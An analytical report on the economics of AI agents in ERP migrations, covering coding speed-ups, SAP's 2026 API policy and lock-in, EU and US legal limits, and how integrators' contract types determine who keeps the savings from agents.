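Producing 1.46 times as many changes in the same time means spending about 32 percent less time on each. If coding is a third of a migration, that saves about a tenth of the total effort. The company had no limits on its AI budget and plenty of new code, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. Models have improved since April 2026, but that mainly increases the speed-up, and the total saving depends more on how much of the work is sped up.

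*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
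| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found that developers wrote 17 times as much code and released 30 percent more software. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces also rose, but the total use of new apps during their first three months did not.

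They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. From the data they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily extra output from one stage can replace human effort at the next. At zero the two would go together in fixed proportions, like pumps and motors. At 0.25 the replacement is still very hard. If the code reaching a stage grows *A* times and human effort stays the same, that stage's output grows by a factor of

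[*θ* × *A*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

where *θ* measures how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming code. With *θ* at one-half, twice as much code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 percent.

As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't speed up limits the total gain. The calculation makes this limit especially low because it holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas a company can move people from coding to testing. The data also exclude enterprise software, and counting releases ignores how much each one contains. A migration is different because it has only one release, the cutover, and the company wants to reach it with fewer hours of work. But it goes through the same sequence of stages, and finance still has to approve the result, however fast the coding is.

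### Work that depends on the client's organisation

Better coding agents alone can't raise the saving to half. Agents would also have to reduce the work that Bain expects to remain, such as redesigning processes, changing the organisation and correcting data. Bain has an interest in that forecast because it sells advice on much of this work, but it also reports that SAP's customers question how the promised savings will be achieved. Agents can probably reduce, to some extent, each of the five kinds of work that are supposed to resist automation.

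**Undocumented knowledge.** Forrester argues that AI agents depend on judgement and experience that employees rarely write down. But companies have often recorded more than they realise. Oliver Dörler, head of AI at Commerzbank, told the Financial Times that outside vendors sometimes spent months studying source code and log files to find out which of the bank's systems depended on one another. AI can now do this analysis within days.

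An agent that could search the manufacturer's contracts might also discover that the hold-back clause lapsed years ago, which it could not learn from the code. SAP (2026) plans a feature called "company memory", a central store of business knowledge that agents can consult and update. An agent could interview the warehouse manager about rules that nobody recorded, but the manager would still have to find the time and remember the exceptions.

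Departments such as sales, finance and the warehouse may argue for months over what counts as a customer, partly because nobody knows how each definition would affect the business. An agent could replay last year's orders under each department's definition and show how many invoices and credit limits would change. McKinsey expects agents to recommend whole process designs within a few days. A company can also avoid many of these arguments by accepting the platform's standard process, although Birmingham had a rule to do this and broke it.

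A conflict of interest remains, because a strict definition may protect finance from bad debts but lose orders for the sales department. The decision may have to wait until a senior executive is free, so it can take a long time even though it involves little work.

**Data ownership.** Cleaning data stalls when no one has the authority to correct a record. The purchasing department may have created a supplier's record, for example, while finance relies on the bank details in it. If an agent finds 3,000 probable duplicates, and 2,700 of them share a tax number and a bank account, the company could let the agent merge those and have people check only the other 300. But someone still has to approve the merging rule and take responsibility if two subsidiaries with a shared account turn out to be separate suppliers. Of the five obstacles, agents may reduce this one most, because a single decision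 can settle thousands of records.

E3 Magazine describes growing concern among SAP customers about who is liable if an agent makes wrong bookings. HFS Research tells clients to ask who is responsible for the outcome when an agent makes a wrong decision. Both mainly discuss agents that run live business processes, but the same question arises if a migration agent moves €10,000 to the wrong account.

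Agents could make the audit cheaper. They can record the reason for every change, test every pair of permissions instead of a sample, and collect the evidence in the form auditors want. SAP plans an assistant for the end of 2026 that automates the testing of financial controls. A supplier could also charge to accept contractual liability for its agents' mistakes. But the customer's directors would still have to sign the accounts, and after a case like Birmingham's they have good reason to ask for human checks, even ones that look redundant.

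**Staff adoption.** McKinsey's forecast of 90 percent less effort covers only preparing the training, not attending it. If 1,000 employees each need two days of training and the material takes 200 days to prepare, the total is 2,200 working days. Cutting the preparation by 90 percent saves 180 of them, or 8 percent. McKinsey expects change management, the work of getting employees to accept and use a new system, to become the main constraint on ERP programmes. Padiachee said change management mattered as much to Standard Bank as the technology.

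Software that guides employees while they work, which SAP already sells, could replace some of the classroom days. Agents could also do more of the daily work in the new system, so that fewer people need to learn its screens. McKinsey expects users to tell agents what they want, check the results and deal with the exceptions. A sales clerk who has entered orders for twenty years may find that change harder than learning a new screen.

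## Vendor rules on access to data and interfaces

All the obstacles described so far would exist even if the old vendor did everything it could to help a customer leave. A vendor can also create obstacles by barring outside software from an interface, charging for data that leaves its platform, or suspending customers who break its terms.

Agents can lower technical switching costs, such as the labour of rewriting ABAP or matching data fields, but not contractual fees. An agent that could copy the pump manufacturer's records in an hour still has to stop if the contract forbids it or SAP's software blocks the request.

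### Why a vendor would add rules

Cheaper migration can give a vendor a reason to add switching costs that it lacked before, because vendors often charge less than the most they could. In the earlier ten-year example, the customer would stay at any price below 11 million a year. If the vendor charges only 10 million because of discounts it granted years ago, making departure harder would gain it nothing unless it also raised its price.

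If agents halve the switching cost, the ceiling falls to 9.5 million. The vendor then has to cut its price by half a million a year or add 5 million to the cost of leaving, which has the same effect over ten years. By raising that cost, access rules that previously would only have annoyed customers now protect the vendor's revenue.

An exit fee of 5 million raises the ceiling on what a vendor can charge by half a million a year. An annual fee for letting outside agents use the system doesn't raise the ceiling, because it is part of what the customer pays to stay. If the ceiling is 9.5 million and the vendor already charges 9 million for its ERP system, it can charge at most another half a million for access before the customer would do better to leave.

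That changes if rivals also charge for access, because the customer would then pay a fee whichever vendor it chose. ServiceNow, which sells workflow management software, announced in 2026 that it would charge for each operation an outside agent carries out on its platform. A JPMorgan analyst called this effectively a tax on customers who use outside agents with their own data, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*.

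Vendors also have a reason to charge for access that has little to do with lock-in, because customers need fewer user licences if agents do the clerks' work. ERP Today's *SAP Shifts to AI Consumption Pricing as Agents Threaten SaaS Revenue Model* reports that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said it would be "foolish" to keep charging by subscription when AI automates so many tasks. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, told investors in July 2026 that customers had grown used to certain discounts over fifty years and that AI let SAP reset its price level completely, according to *SAP电话会*, 杨's Chinese report on the call.

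### What SAP's API policy prohibits

SAP published its API policy on 27 April 2026. The policy is just over a page long and is part of the documentation of each product it comes with (SAP, 2026).

A published API is one that SAP lists in its online catalogue, the Business Accelerator Hub, or identifies in a product's documentation. Customers may use it for the purposes described there, such as connecting a web shop or synchronizing two sets of records. They have to check for themselves that every interface they use is published. They must not use SAP's other interfaces unless the documentation or SAP permits it.

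SAP also prohibits customers from using published APIs for competitive analysis, for undocumented purposes or in ways that endanger the system's performance or security. It allows customers to extract or copy data on a large scale, or to connect AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", only through routes it has endorsed.

Suppose a program at the manufacturer checks the stock of motors every night and orders more when fewer than 20 are left. It follows fixed rules, so the AI restriction doesn't apply. If the company replaces it with an outside agent that uses stock, prices and delivery times to decide what to order, the agent needs an endorsed route, even if it makes the same requests as the program.

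SAP's API policy allows the company to monitor how customers use its APIs and to slow, suspend or end access for those who break the rules. It also forbids workarounds through proxies, gateways, custom code or "impersonation techniques". The last term may cover an agent that logs in as a clerk and works through the screens, but this is unclear because the policy is about APIs.

Customers' own programs in SAP have names that begin with Z or Y, to distinguish them from SAP's code. According to an SAP presentation, customers may still build interfaces under those names, but any call from these interfaces to SAP's own APIs must comply with the policy.

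| Interface or use | Position under the policy and SAP's guidance |
|---|---|
| Published API, used as documented | Permitted and supported, within rate limits |
| Interface built by the customer (Z or Y names) | Permitted, but not as a way around the limits |
| SAP interface without public documentation | Prohibited in the policy unless SAP permits it; "at own risk" in the presentation |
| ODP-RFC, for sending data to outside systems | Prohibited, and blocked by a software patch |
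| Outside AI agent | Permitted through an endorsed route |

The two documents conflict in the third row. A manufacturer that connected its warehouse through an undocumented interface ten years ago is in breach under the policy but only unsupported under the presentation. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), an article by the American SAP user group on a webinar SAP gave on 30 June, reports that a participant raised the difference in tone between the policy and SAP's FAQ. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how to work within it.

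### The routes for outside agents

SAP prefers outside agents to hand their tasks to its own agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different companies send each other work. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would ask SAP's assistant, Joule, to order 15 motors, and SAP's agents would work out which records to read and which steps to take. Christof Momm, a software architect at SAP, argued in the webinar that SAP's agents "have the context" and so make fewer needless requests.

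The other main route is the MCP Gateway, which turns selected APIs into tools that any agent can use through the Model Context Protocol. The customer decides which tools to offer. Each agent registers, receives its own credentials and sends its requests through the gateway, which enforces limits and keeps a log. The outside agent still does the planning, so its maker keeps the more valuable part of the work, whereas under A2A much of that part passes to SAP.

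Customers may also run an MCP server from another supplier, an option SAP added after the policy came out. Momm said they do so at "their own risk", since they have to handle security and maintenance themselves. For large extractions, SAP directs customers to Business Data Cloud, its paid service for storing and analysing company data.

### Load, security and control

SAP's two main reasons for the policy are load and security. Software agents send requests in bursts, and an agent with little information about the system may work by trial and error. Momm said that load in some products grew sharply enough for SAP to slow certain customers down so that others could work normally. Security is a concern because an agent with valid credentials can do a lot of damage if an attacker has tampered with the tools it uses. SAP had to deal with one such incident, involving LiteLLM, a widely used AI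 component.

Both problems are real, but they don't explain the whole policy. A limit on the number of requests would protect the system equally well from an outside agent, a badly written program and one of SAP's own agents. The ban on competitive analysis has nothing to do with load. A customer that runs ECC on its own servers bears most of the consequences of overloading them.

DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, reached a similar view two days after publication. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), DSAG accepted SAP's security concerns as legitimate but found that the restrictions appear to go beyond what is technically necessary. Its main complaint was that the policy depends on an online catalogue and product documentation, and it is unclear whether either is part of the customer's contract. If SAP can edit the catalogue, it can change what a customer may do without renegotiating the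 contract. DSAG also noted that many partners' add-on products rely on undocumented interfaces, and asked for longer transition periods, clear prices and written protection for existing connections.

In May, Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) made the harsher charge that SAP is forcing traffic through products it can meter because its own AI is losing to rivals' AI among SAP customers. As evidence, it cites SAP's giveaways, including free use of Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building agents, until the end of 2026. DSAG's chairman, Jens Hungershausen, later said that most member companies use AI from suppliers other than SAP, according to Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026). His statement fits both Forrester's account of SAP's motive and SAP's claim that outside agents are sending it far more traffic.

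Forrester told customers that outside agents could reach SAP data only through Joule agents, but this is out of date because SAP now also accepts the MCP routes. Forrester's question about money has held up better. Klein told investors that "customer's data is customer's data" and that SAP would not charge for access to it, but that SAP would protect the "domain knowhow" in the ERP system. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* takes this know-how to include the process logic and the model that gives the data their meaning. Klein's distinction is easy to defend in principle, but in practice an agent needs both the data and the know-how, and SAP controls access to them.

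### Enforcement and prices since June 2026

Enforcement began on 9 June with a patch for one interface, ODP-RFC. SAP built the interface for internal use, but outside tools had come to rely on it to copy large amounts of data, for example from the ledger to a reporting system. The patch blocks that use. Affected customers can suspend the block until 31 December 2026, after which it becomes permanent. They can also extract the same data through OData, a documented web protocol that SAP had no plans to restrict when ASUG reported on the webinar.

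ODP-RFC was still the only prohibited interface in July. Momm expected SAP to flag more interfaces over time, and SAP is preparing automatic checks to find forbidden calls in customers' code. SAP promises to talk to customers before it restricts other connections.

SAP has softened the policy mainly through its published answers, which had reached version 1.3 by the time the security firm SecurityBridge described them. In them, SAP says that the policy doesn't by itself change a customer's licence and that it does not mean to ban outside AI or data tools. But SAP can withdraw an answer on a website more easily than a term in a contract. SAPinsider reports that VASPP, a German SAP partner, warns that SAP will enforce the policy when contracts come up for renewal. Many ECC customers will sign new contracts when they move to S/4HANA, and the best time to get the softer terms into those contracts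 is before they commit.

By 30 October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, was describing the AI platform as generally available and claiming "full interoperability" with outside agents through its agent gateway (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). Only about 20 customers had tried the MCP Gateway before its release in the summer, so there is little experience yet of how well these routes work under load.

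The largest unknown is what SAP will charge from 2027. SAP lets customers run their own agents in Joule Studio for free until the end of 2026, and charges 0.02 "AI Units" for each action by one of its ready-made agents. At 50,000 actions a month, the manufacturer would use 1,000 units a month. Forrester noted in May that SAP had not disclosed its prices from 2027 for Joule Studio, heavy traffic through the agent gateway or A2A, and SAP does not seem to have published a price list for them since. SAPinsider found separate pricing schemes for the parts of the platform and no final price for the hub that manages agents. Forrester advised customers to put price ceilings into every renewal signed in 2026.

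SAP does publish a price for moving data out of Business Data Cloud, in prepaid "capacity units". In Raver (2026), in *Breaking Down the SAP BDC Pricing Model*, a presentation by an SAP vice president, the first ten blocks of 20 gigabytes cost 500 units each, and the rate falls in steps to 35 units after the hundredth block. Moving 1,000 gigabytes, or 50 blocks, therefore costs

10 × 500 + 15 × 350 + 25 × 200 = 15,250 units.

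Sharing the same amount with Databricks or SAP Snowflake, two data platforms for which SAP offers a connector, costs 185 units for transfer between regions, plus a small charge for requests. The services differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in price is more than eightyfold. Klein's promise not to charge for access to data can't cover copying it out of this service in bulk.

### Leaving SAP and building on top of it

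The policy probably adds little to a company's cost of leaving SAP all at once. The company has to copy its data out only a few times, for rehearsals and the cutover, and it can use a documented route. An agent that translates ABAP can work on an exported copy of the code without calling the live system.

Restrictions on data access affect gradual departures more than sudden ones. A company that moves purchasing to a rival this year and finance two years later needs the two systems to exchange data in the meantime. If SAP limits or charges for bulk copying, running both becomes more expensive, and switching everything over in one weekend looks cheaper by comparison, despite the risk. Lidl's country-by-country approach allowed it to back out. Rules that discourage a gradual approach raise the expected cost of leaving, even if the fees themselves are modest.

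The policy most directly affects companies that keep SAP and run another supplier's agents on top of it, which is what Zhou and Amble expect companies to do. SAP can prevent this by controlling how those agents reach the records, or take a share of the revenue by charging for each request. Making migration hard can't prevent it, because these companies aren't migrating.

CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* describes a more sympathetic view, that SAP is targeting only agents that act directly on live business systems and isn't trying to keep all AI away from its data. Those agents can do the most harm if they go wrong, but they are also the most likely to replace what SAP sells.

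### Definitions, permissions and workflow history

An agent with full access to the manufacturer's data may still lack the context to use them. To handle the utility's next order, it needs definitions (the depots share one credit limit), permissions (who may approve a late delivery) and workflow history (finance has accepted the utility's late payments every spring because of how the utility's budget works). A vendor that stores this context in a form only its own agents can use has a new kind of lock-in.

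SAP is assembling this kind of knowledge. Its Knowledge Graph, a map of how business terms and records relate, gives Joule what Tredger calls a structured semantic foundation, and its planned "company memory" would add what employees and agents learn. Each correction a clerk makes would slightly improve SAP's agents but not a rival's. If the manufacturer switched vendors after five years, it could export every order and still lose much of what made its agents useful.

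This is still a forecast, because SAP's platform is new and most DSAG members get their AI elsewhere, so few companies can have built up much history in it. Agents can also rebuild some of the missing knowledge. For example, an agent with access to ten years of orders and approvals could infer that finance forgives late payments in spring. This part of the lock-in is technical, and better models will weaken it, but only if the customer can extract the history. Access rules could therefore preserve a switching cost that agents would otherwise remove.

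Open protocols don't solve the problem. In its presentation, SAP promises that A2A will mean "no vendor lock-in" because agents from different suppliers can work together. A2A does make it easier to replace one agent with another, but it doesn't move the definitions that all the agents depend on.

Semantic portability would mean a customer could take this knowledge to another platform and use it there. The export would have to contain each definition and the data fields it applies to, so that "customer" came with the rule for counting depots. It would have to include permissions as rules with their exceptions, not just a list of who can open which screen. The history would need to record who decided what, when and on what information, including cases where a person overruled an agent. The contract would have to settle who owns a rule that the customer's staff wrote inside a structure SAP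 designed.

The manufacturer could test an export by giving it to a different supplier's agent and replaying last year's orders, since checking only that the file opens without errors would show very little. If the new agent blocked the same invoices and asked the same managers for approval, the knowledge would be portable.

Herzig concedes part of the point. He said that tailoring a use to one AI model inevitably brings some lock-in, while companies with fairly generic uses can still switch models. The same must be true of the underlying platform. This is a problem for customers because the tailored uses are usually the valuable ones.

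### Legal limits

In July 2026 SAP's commitments to the European Commission on maintenance and support became binding. They followed an investigation, opened in September 2025, into support for ERP software that customers run on their own premises. The Commission's concerns included customers' inability to drop SAP's support for licences they no longer used, and the back fees SAP charged those who left its support and later returned. The fairer terms make it easier for customers to stay on ECC with help from an independent firm, but they don't restrict SAP's API policy or give outside agents any access.

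The EU Data Act's rules on switching have applied since 12 September 2025 to providers of cloud services, including rented software, wherever the provider is based, as long as the customer is in the EU. Providers can require at most two months' notice before a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete its part, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for transferring the data out.

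SAP's policy expressly leaves such legal duties intact. The duties have gaps, however:

- They don't cover software on a customer's own servers, which is how many companies still run ECC.
- A provider can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.
- Services built mostly to one customer's specification are exempt from some of the rules, including the ban on switching charges.
- The data a customer can take along exclude anything protected by the provider's intellectual property rights or trade secrets.

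The last exclusion matters most for semantic portability. Klein calls the know-how in SAP's ERP system intellectual property, so a customer that asks for the system's definitions and process logic may be asking for information the law lets SAP withhold.

The Data Act also lets a cloud provider charge customers who use two cloud services side by side for transferring data out, but no more than the transfer costs the provider. SAP's outbound price drops from 500 units to 35 for the same block of data, which is hard to explain by network costs alone. Whether the rule covers this charge is a legal question, but European customers have good reason to raise it.

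Competition law is the remaining limit on vendors' control over access. The German company Celonis sells process mining software, which reconstructs how a business really works from the time-stamped records in its ERP system. Celonis needs a constant supply of data from SAP, and it competes with Signavio, which SAP bought in 2021. In March 2025 Celonis sued SAP in a federal court in California, alleging that SAP was using its control over ERP data to make outside process mining too expensive for customers and push them towards its own product. SAP contests the claims.

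The original complaint came 13 months before the API policy, but the underlying dispute is much the same. American law gives even a dominant company wide freedom to choose whom it deals with, which favours SAP. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a ski operator with most of the local slopes ended a profitable joint ticket with its only rival. Later rulings have kept that exception narrow. An outside supplier would have its best chance of using the exception where SAP withdrew a form of access it had long tolerated, and ODP-RFC looks more like that than anything else in the policy.

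## How integrators charge, and who keeps the savings

If agents take 40,000 hours of work out of a project, either the client pays less or the integrator earns more. Premise 4 is that the client keeps the savings. That depends on the contract and on how soon the client can negotiate a new one.

### Hours, rates and the pyramid

An integrator's profit depends on its hourly rate, its staff costs, and its utilisation, which is the share of staff time that clients pay for. Suppose a consultant works 2,000 hours a year and costs the firm $180,000, including benefits and office space. If clients pay for 90 percent of those hours at $150 each, the firm takes in $270,000 and makes $90,000. If they pay for 75 percent, it takes in $225,000 and makes $45,000. Profit halves because the firm pays for the consultant's time whether or not a client does.

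Junior staff work most of the hours. Maister (2004) uses the trade's names for the three levels of staff in *The Anatomy of a Consulting Firm*. "Finders" win clients and design projects, "minders" manage teams, and "grinders" do the analysis. A firm's leverage is the number of juniors for each senior.

Maister's example is an invented firm with four seniors. A typical project takes half of one senior's time and all the time of one manager and three juniors. The firm expects clients to pay for 75 percent of the seniors' and managers' time and 90 percent of the juniors'. The four seniors can therefore run six projects (4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5), and the firm needs eight managers (6 ÷ 0.75) and 20 juniors (18 ÷ 0.9) to staff them.

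Each senior brings in $300,000 a year in fees and has $40,000 of overheads, so a senior who worked alone would make $260,000. With seven employees for each senior, each senior makes $420,000. The extra $160,000 is 38 percent of a senior's profit (Maister says "about 60 percent", which doesn't match these numbers), and it comes from charging clients more for the employees' time than it costs. The largest integrators have shareholders where Maister's firm has partners, but they make money from junior staff in the same way.

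Routine work is valuable to an integrator because juniors can do it. The first time a firm maps a pump manufacturer's data to S/4HANA, it may need experienced people. By the fifth time, juniors can follow the earlier projects, and the client may still pay nearly the full price for what looks like custom work. According to Maister, consulting firms make the most money this way and pass on only some of the saving to clients, if any.

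Agents are best at this kind of work, such as converting old programs and matching fields. If each project needed one junior instead of three, the hypothetical firm would need about seven juniors instead of 20. Assuming every employee contributes equally to profit, each senior would then make about $345,000, unless the firm raised its prices or won more projects.

### One project under several contracts

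Suppose a project takes 100,000 hours. The integrator charges $150 an hour and each hour costs it $100, so the client pays $15 million and the integrator makes a $5 million profit. If agents then cut the work to 60,000 hours, the integrator's costs fall from $10 million to $6 million.

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client now pays $9 million, of which $3 million is the integrator's profit. The client saves $6 million: $4 million because the work costs the integrator less to do, and $2 million in profit it would have paid on the hours no longer billed.

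If the two sides have already signed a fixed-price contract, the client still pays $15 million. The integrator keeps the whole saving until the contract ends, and its profit rises to $9 million. If its rivals have similar agents by then, and everyone bids for the next project at the old profit margin of one-third, the price falls to $9 million and the profit to $3 million.

| Contract (all figures in millions) | Client pays | Integrator's cost | Integrator's profit |
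|---|---|---|---|
| Either type, before agents | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Time and materials, same hourly rate | $9 | $6 | $3 |
| Time and materials, rate raised to $183 | $11 | $6 | $5 |
| Fixed price, already signed | $15 | $6 | $9 |
| Fixed price, saving shared equally | $13 | $6 | $7 |
| Next contract, competitive bids at the old margin | $9 | $6 | $3 |

Hourly billing doesn't have to hurt an integrator that uses agents. If it charged about $183 an hour, it would make the same $5 million as before, and the client would still save $4 million. But a purchasing department that compares hourly rates may reject a firm that charges 22 percent more, even if its total bill is lower.

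A 40 percent cut in hours is also more than most clients can expect today. UpperEdge, which advises companies that buy from integrators, reports in *The State of the SI Market in 2026* (2026) that productivity gains on live ERP programmes are less than half of the 40 to 50 percent that analysts project. With a 20 percent cut, the integrator would make $4 million under time and materials and $7 million under the old fixed price.

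These profits also assume that the integrator finds other work for the consultants it no longer needs, or stops paying them. If it does neither, its costs stay at $10 million, so it loses $1 million under time and materials and makes $5 million under the fixed price, the same as without agents. An integrator with a full order book therefore has much more to gain from agents than one whose staff are already waiting for work.

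### The cost of running agents

Model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Suppose the agents on this project use $600,000 worth of tokens. Under the old fixed price, the integrator pays for them and its profit falls from $9 million to $8.4 million. Under a time-and-materials contract that doesn't mention AI, the integrator also pays for them, and its profit is $2.4 million. It is then paying for tools that reduce its revenue, so it will want the client to pay for the tokens.

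In the next round of bidding, total costs would be $6.6 million, and the price at the old margin would be $9.9 million. Agents would still be worth using as long as they cost less than $4 million, the cost of the labour they replace. Sessions in the shopping mall experiment averaged about $4 each, but a migration needs many rounds of testing and repair, and neither side can accurately predict how many when it signs the contract.

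Companies have begun to notice their token bills. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the firm was building a practice to help clients control their token use (*Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2026). She did not think these bills were yet materially reducing what clients spent on services.

### Paying for outcomes

Under outcome-based pricing, the fee depends on a measured business result, such as lower inventory or fewer incorrect invoices. With a fixed price, the client pays for a working system even if the business gains nothing from it. An integrator with an outcome-based contract can use as many AI agents as it likes without reducing its fee.

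The result is hard to measure. Suppose the pump manufacturer promises its integrator a quarter of any reduction in stock over the first year. Stock falls from $20 million to $16 million, so the fee is $1 million. But a large order from the water utility may have caused the fall, and the two sides would have to agree on what the stock would have been under the old system. The integrator could also earn the fee by setting reorder levels so low that the factory keeps running out of motors.

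A contractor with a strong reason to cut costs may neglect quality. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) explains that a contractor has several tasks and the contract rewards only some of them. The manufacturer could add a target for late deliveries, but every new target needs its own baseline and gives the parties something else to dispute.

Integrators also take on more risk under this kind of contract, because most large technology programmes miss their financial targets. An integrator with a 30 percent chance of success, in line with McKinsey's figures, that was paid only if it succeeded would need a fee of $30 million to expect the $9 million it could earn from a fixed price. A base fee of $6 million plus a $10 million bonus for success would have the same expected value, and the base fee would cover the integrator's costs even if the programme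 failed.

Forrester advises clients to renegotiate their contracts around outcomes, resilience and accountability instead of engineering capacity. That reasonably describes what clients need from an integrator once code is cheap. But resilience is even harder to price than stock, because a system that runs for a year without failing may be well built or may have avoided failure by luck.

### Why complex projects are often billed by the hour

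Clients had good reasons to pay by the hour before AI agents existed. Construction clients face a similar choice between a fixed price and a cost-plus contract, in which they reimburse the builder's costs and pay a fee on top. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) shows why cost-plus contracts suit more complex projects.

A builder with a fixed price has a strong reason to keep costs down. But when the plans turn out to be wrong, the two sides have to renegotiate, which wastes time and money. Under a cost-plus contract, the client pays for the change and the work continues. In the simplified model from Bajari and colleagues, *τ* is the probability that the plans cover everything that happens. Leaving aside the cost of writing the plans, the fixed price is better for the client when

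(1 − *τ*) × loss from renegotiation < costs saved by the stronger incentive.

Suppose the stronger incentive under a fixed price saves $2 million, and renegotiation would cost the client $5 million. A fixed price is then better as long as the chance of an unforeseen change is below 40 percent. The client can lower that chance by writing more detailed plans, but these cost more for complex projects. Clients with complex projects therefore leave more out of their plans and prefer a contract that is easy to change.

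Bajari and colleagues tested this with records of about 4,100 private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Clients were more likely to negotiate with a chosen builder, instead of inviting bids, when a project was larger or involved more kinds of work. The records don't give the type of contract, so the link to cost-plus is inferred from the industry's habit of using it for negotiated projects. The losses from changes can be large. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, estimates that the cost of adapting to changes in highway paving averaged about ten percent of the winning bid.

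A migration is complex in much the same way, because nobody knows what is in 5,000 custom programs until someone has read them, just as a builder may not know what is under the ground. Time and materials handles such surprises as well as cost-plus does, but it gives the integrator a worse incentive, because each extra hour adds to its profit. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee of $5 million, the client in the earlier example would pay $11 million after agents cut the hours, and the integrator would lose nothing by using the agents.

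AI makes fixed prices safer. Agents can read all of the custom code before anyone signs a contract, so the plans can cover more of what will happen. At Commerzbank, analysis that once took vendors months now takes days, which suggests that this is already practical.

But agents also reduce how much the stronger incentive saves. If they make the work 40 percent cheaper under either contract, those savings fall from $2 million to $1.2 million. With the same $5 million loss from renegotiation, the fixed price is the better choice only if the chance of an unforeseen change is below 24 percent. Code changes may become cheaper, which would reduce that loss, but the two sides can still spend weeks arguing about who should pay for them.

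The plans also can't cover the speed of AI progress. A company that signs a three-year fixed-price contract today may find after a year that the remaining work costs half as much as expected. It could ask for annual price reviews or shorter contracts.

Fixed prices will probably spread first to work the parties can count and test, such as converting 3,000 programs. Hourly billing still suits the months when sales, finance and warehouse staff decide how to define a customer, and one contract can include both kinds of pricing.

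A client that asks for fixed bids should first have its own AI agents examine the code. In construction, a builder who spots a flaw in the plans may bid low to win the job, then make up the difference by charging for changes. An integrator whose agents find 400 programs missing from the specification could likewise bid low and charge extra for them later.

### What has happened to prices

About 60 percent of Accenture's work was fixed-price in the year to August 2025, up about ten percentage points in three years, according to its *First Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025). The figure covers all of Accenture's services. An analyst on the call said the share was above the industry norm, so other integrators may still depend more on hourly billing.

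Accenture's finance chief, Angie Park, attributed the increase to the firm's own software platforms and to clients who want more certainty about cost and delivery. UpperEdge argues instead that integrators are driving the increase to keep the savings from AI and to prevent clients from seeing how few hours the work now takes.

UpperEdge is right about the incentive, as the $9 million profit in the example shows. But the incentive explains the increase over those three years less convincingly, because most of it must have come before agents could do much of the work. Some clients also want fixed prices. Bristol Myers Squibb, the American drugmaker, has pressed its advisers to cut their costs or replace hourly billing with fixed prices or performance fees, according to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

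Greg Meyers, the drugmaker's technology chief, said he was "totally fine for this to be margin-expanding for them" as long as his company shared in the savings. He added that if his company isn't satisfied, taking the work in-house has never been easier. In the example, he might accept a new fixed price of $13 million, which would leave the integrator a $7 million profit, but not the old price of $15 million. His threat matters because a client with a realistic alternative doesn't have to wait for rival integrators to bid the price down.

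Maintenance contracts often include a yearly price cut. Sweet told analysts that integrators have long signed contracts that depend on using more technology over time to raise productivity. Even under a fixed price, such contracts give the client part of the saving in advance, and the integrator then has to achieve it. McKinsey reports that the yearly efficiency gain clients expect in application maintenance has roughly doubled.

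McKinsey doesn't give the old or new percentage. If the expected gain rose from 4 to 8 percent a year, a five-year contract that starts at $10 million a year would bring in $42.6 million instead of $46.2 million. The integrator would still gain if agents reduced its costs by more than 8 percent a year. Clients' expectations are the clearest sign so far that they intend to claim the savings, although expectations aren't signed prices.

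If integrators were keeping large savings, their profit margins should be rising. If Accenture had cut the cost of its fixed-price work by a tenth and kept its prices the same, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, would have risen by about four percentage points. Accenture reported a gross margin of 32.8 percent for the quarter to May 2026, compared with 32.9 percent a year earlier. The savings may have been small, or clients may have received them, or higher pay may have absorbed them. The margin alone can't show which, but it is hard to reconcile with Accenture keeping large savings. IBM's consulting business fits UpperEdge's account better, since its profit rose about 15 percent on nearly flat revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

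### Whether firms paid by the hour can adopt agents

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen argued that successful companies often miss a new technology because adopting it would hurt the business that earns their profits. In the a16z essay, Tessera's founder applies this to integrators, arguing that doing the work with software and charging for outcomes could cut their revenue per migration to about a tenth of what it is now, and that everything about how they hire, train and sell depends on the old model.

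The argument holds for time-and-materials work at an unchanged rate. The integrator in the example loses $2 million of profit by using agents. Individual partners may resist agents even more than the firm does because, according to Meyers, their pay usually depends on selling more to the same client every year.

The incentive reverses once the integrator has signed a fixed-price contract, because it then gains $4 million by removing the same hours. About 60 percent of Accenture's work is on such terms, so it has an immediate reason to use agents there. The integrator loses revenue later, when the next contract is worth $9 million instead of $15 million.

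Refusing to use agents doesn't protect the $15 million either. If a rival bids $9 million, an integrator without agents would lose money by matching the price, because the job would cost it $10 million. It has to either use agents and make a $3 million profit or lose the contract. The dilemma can delay adoption at a firm that faces little competition or whose clients don't check the hours, but it is a poor reason to think that all the large integrators will hold off.

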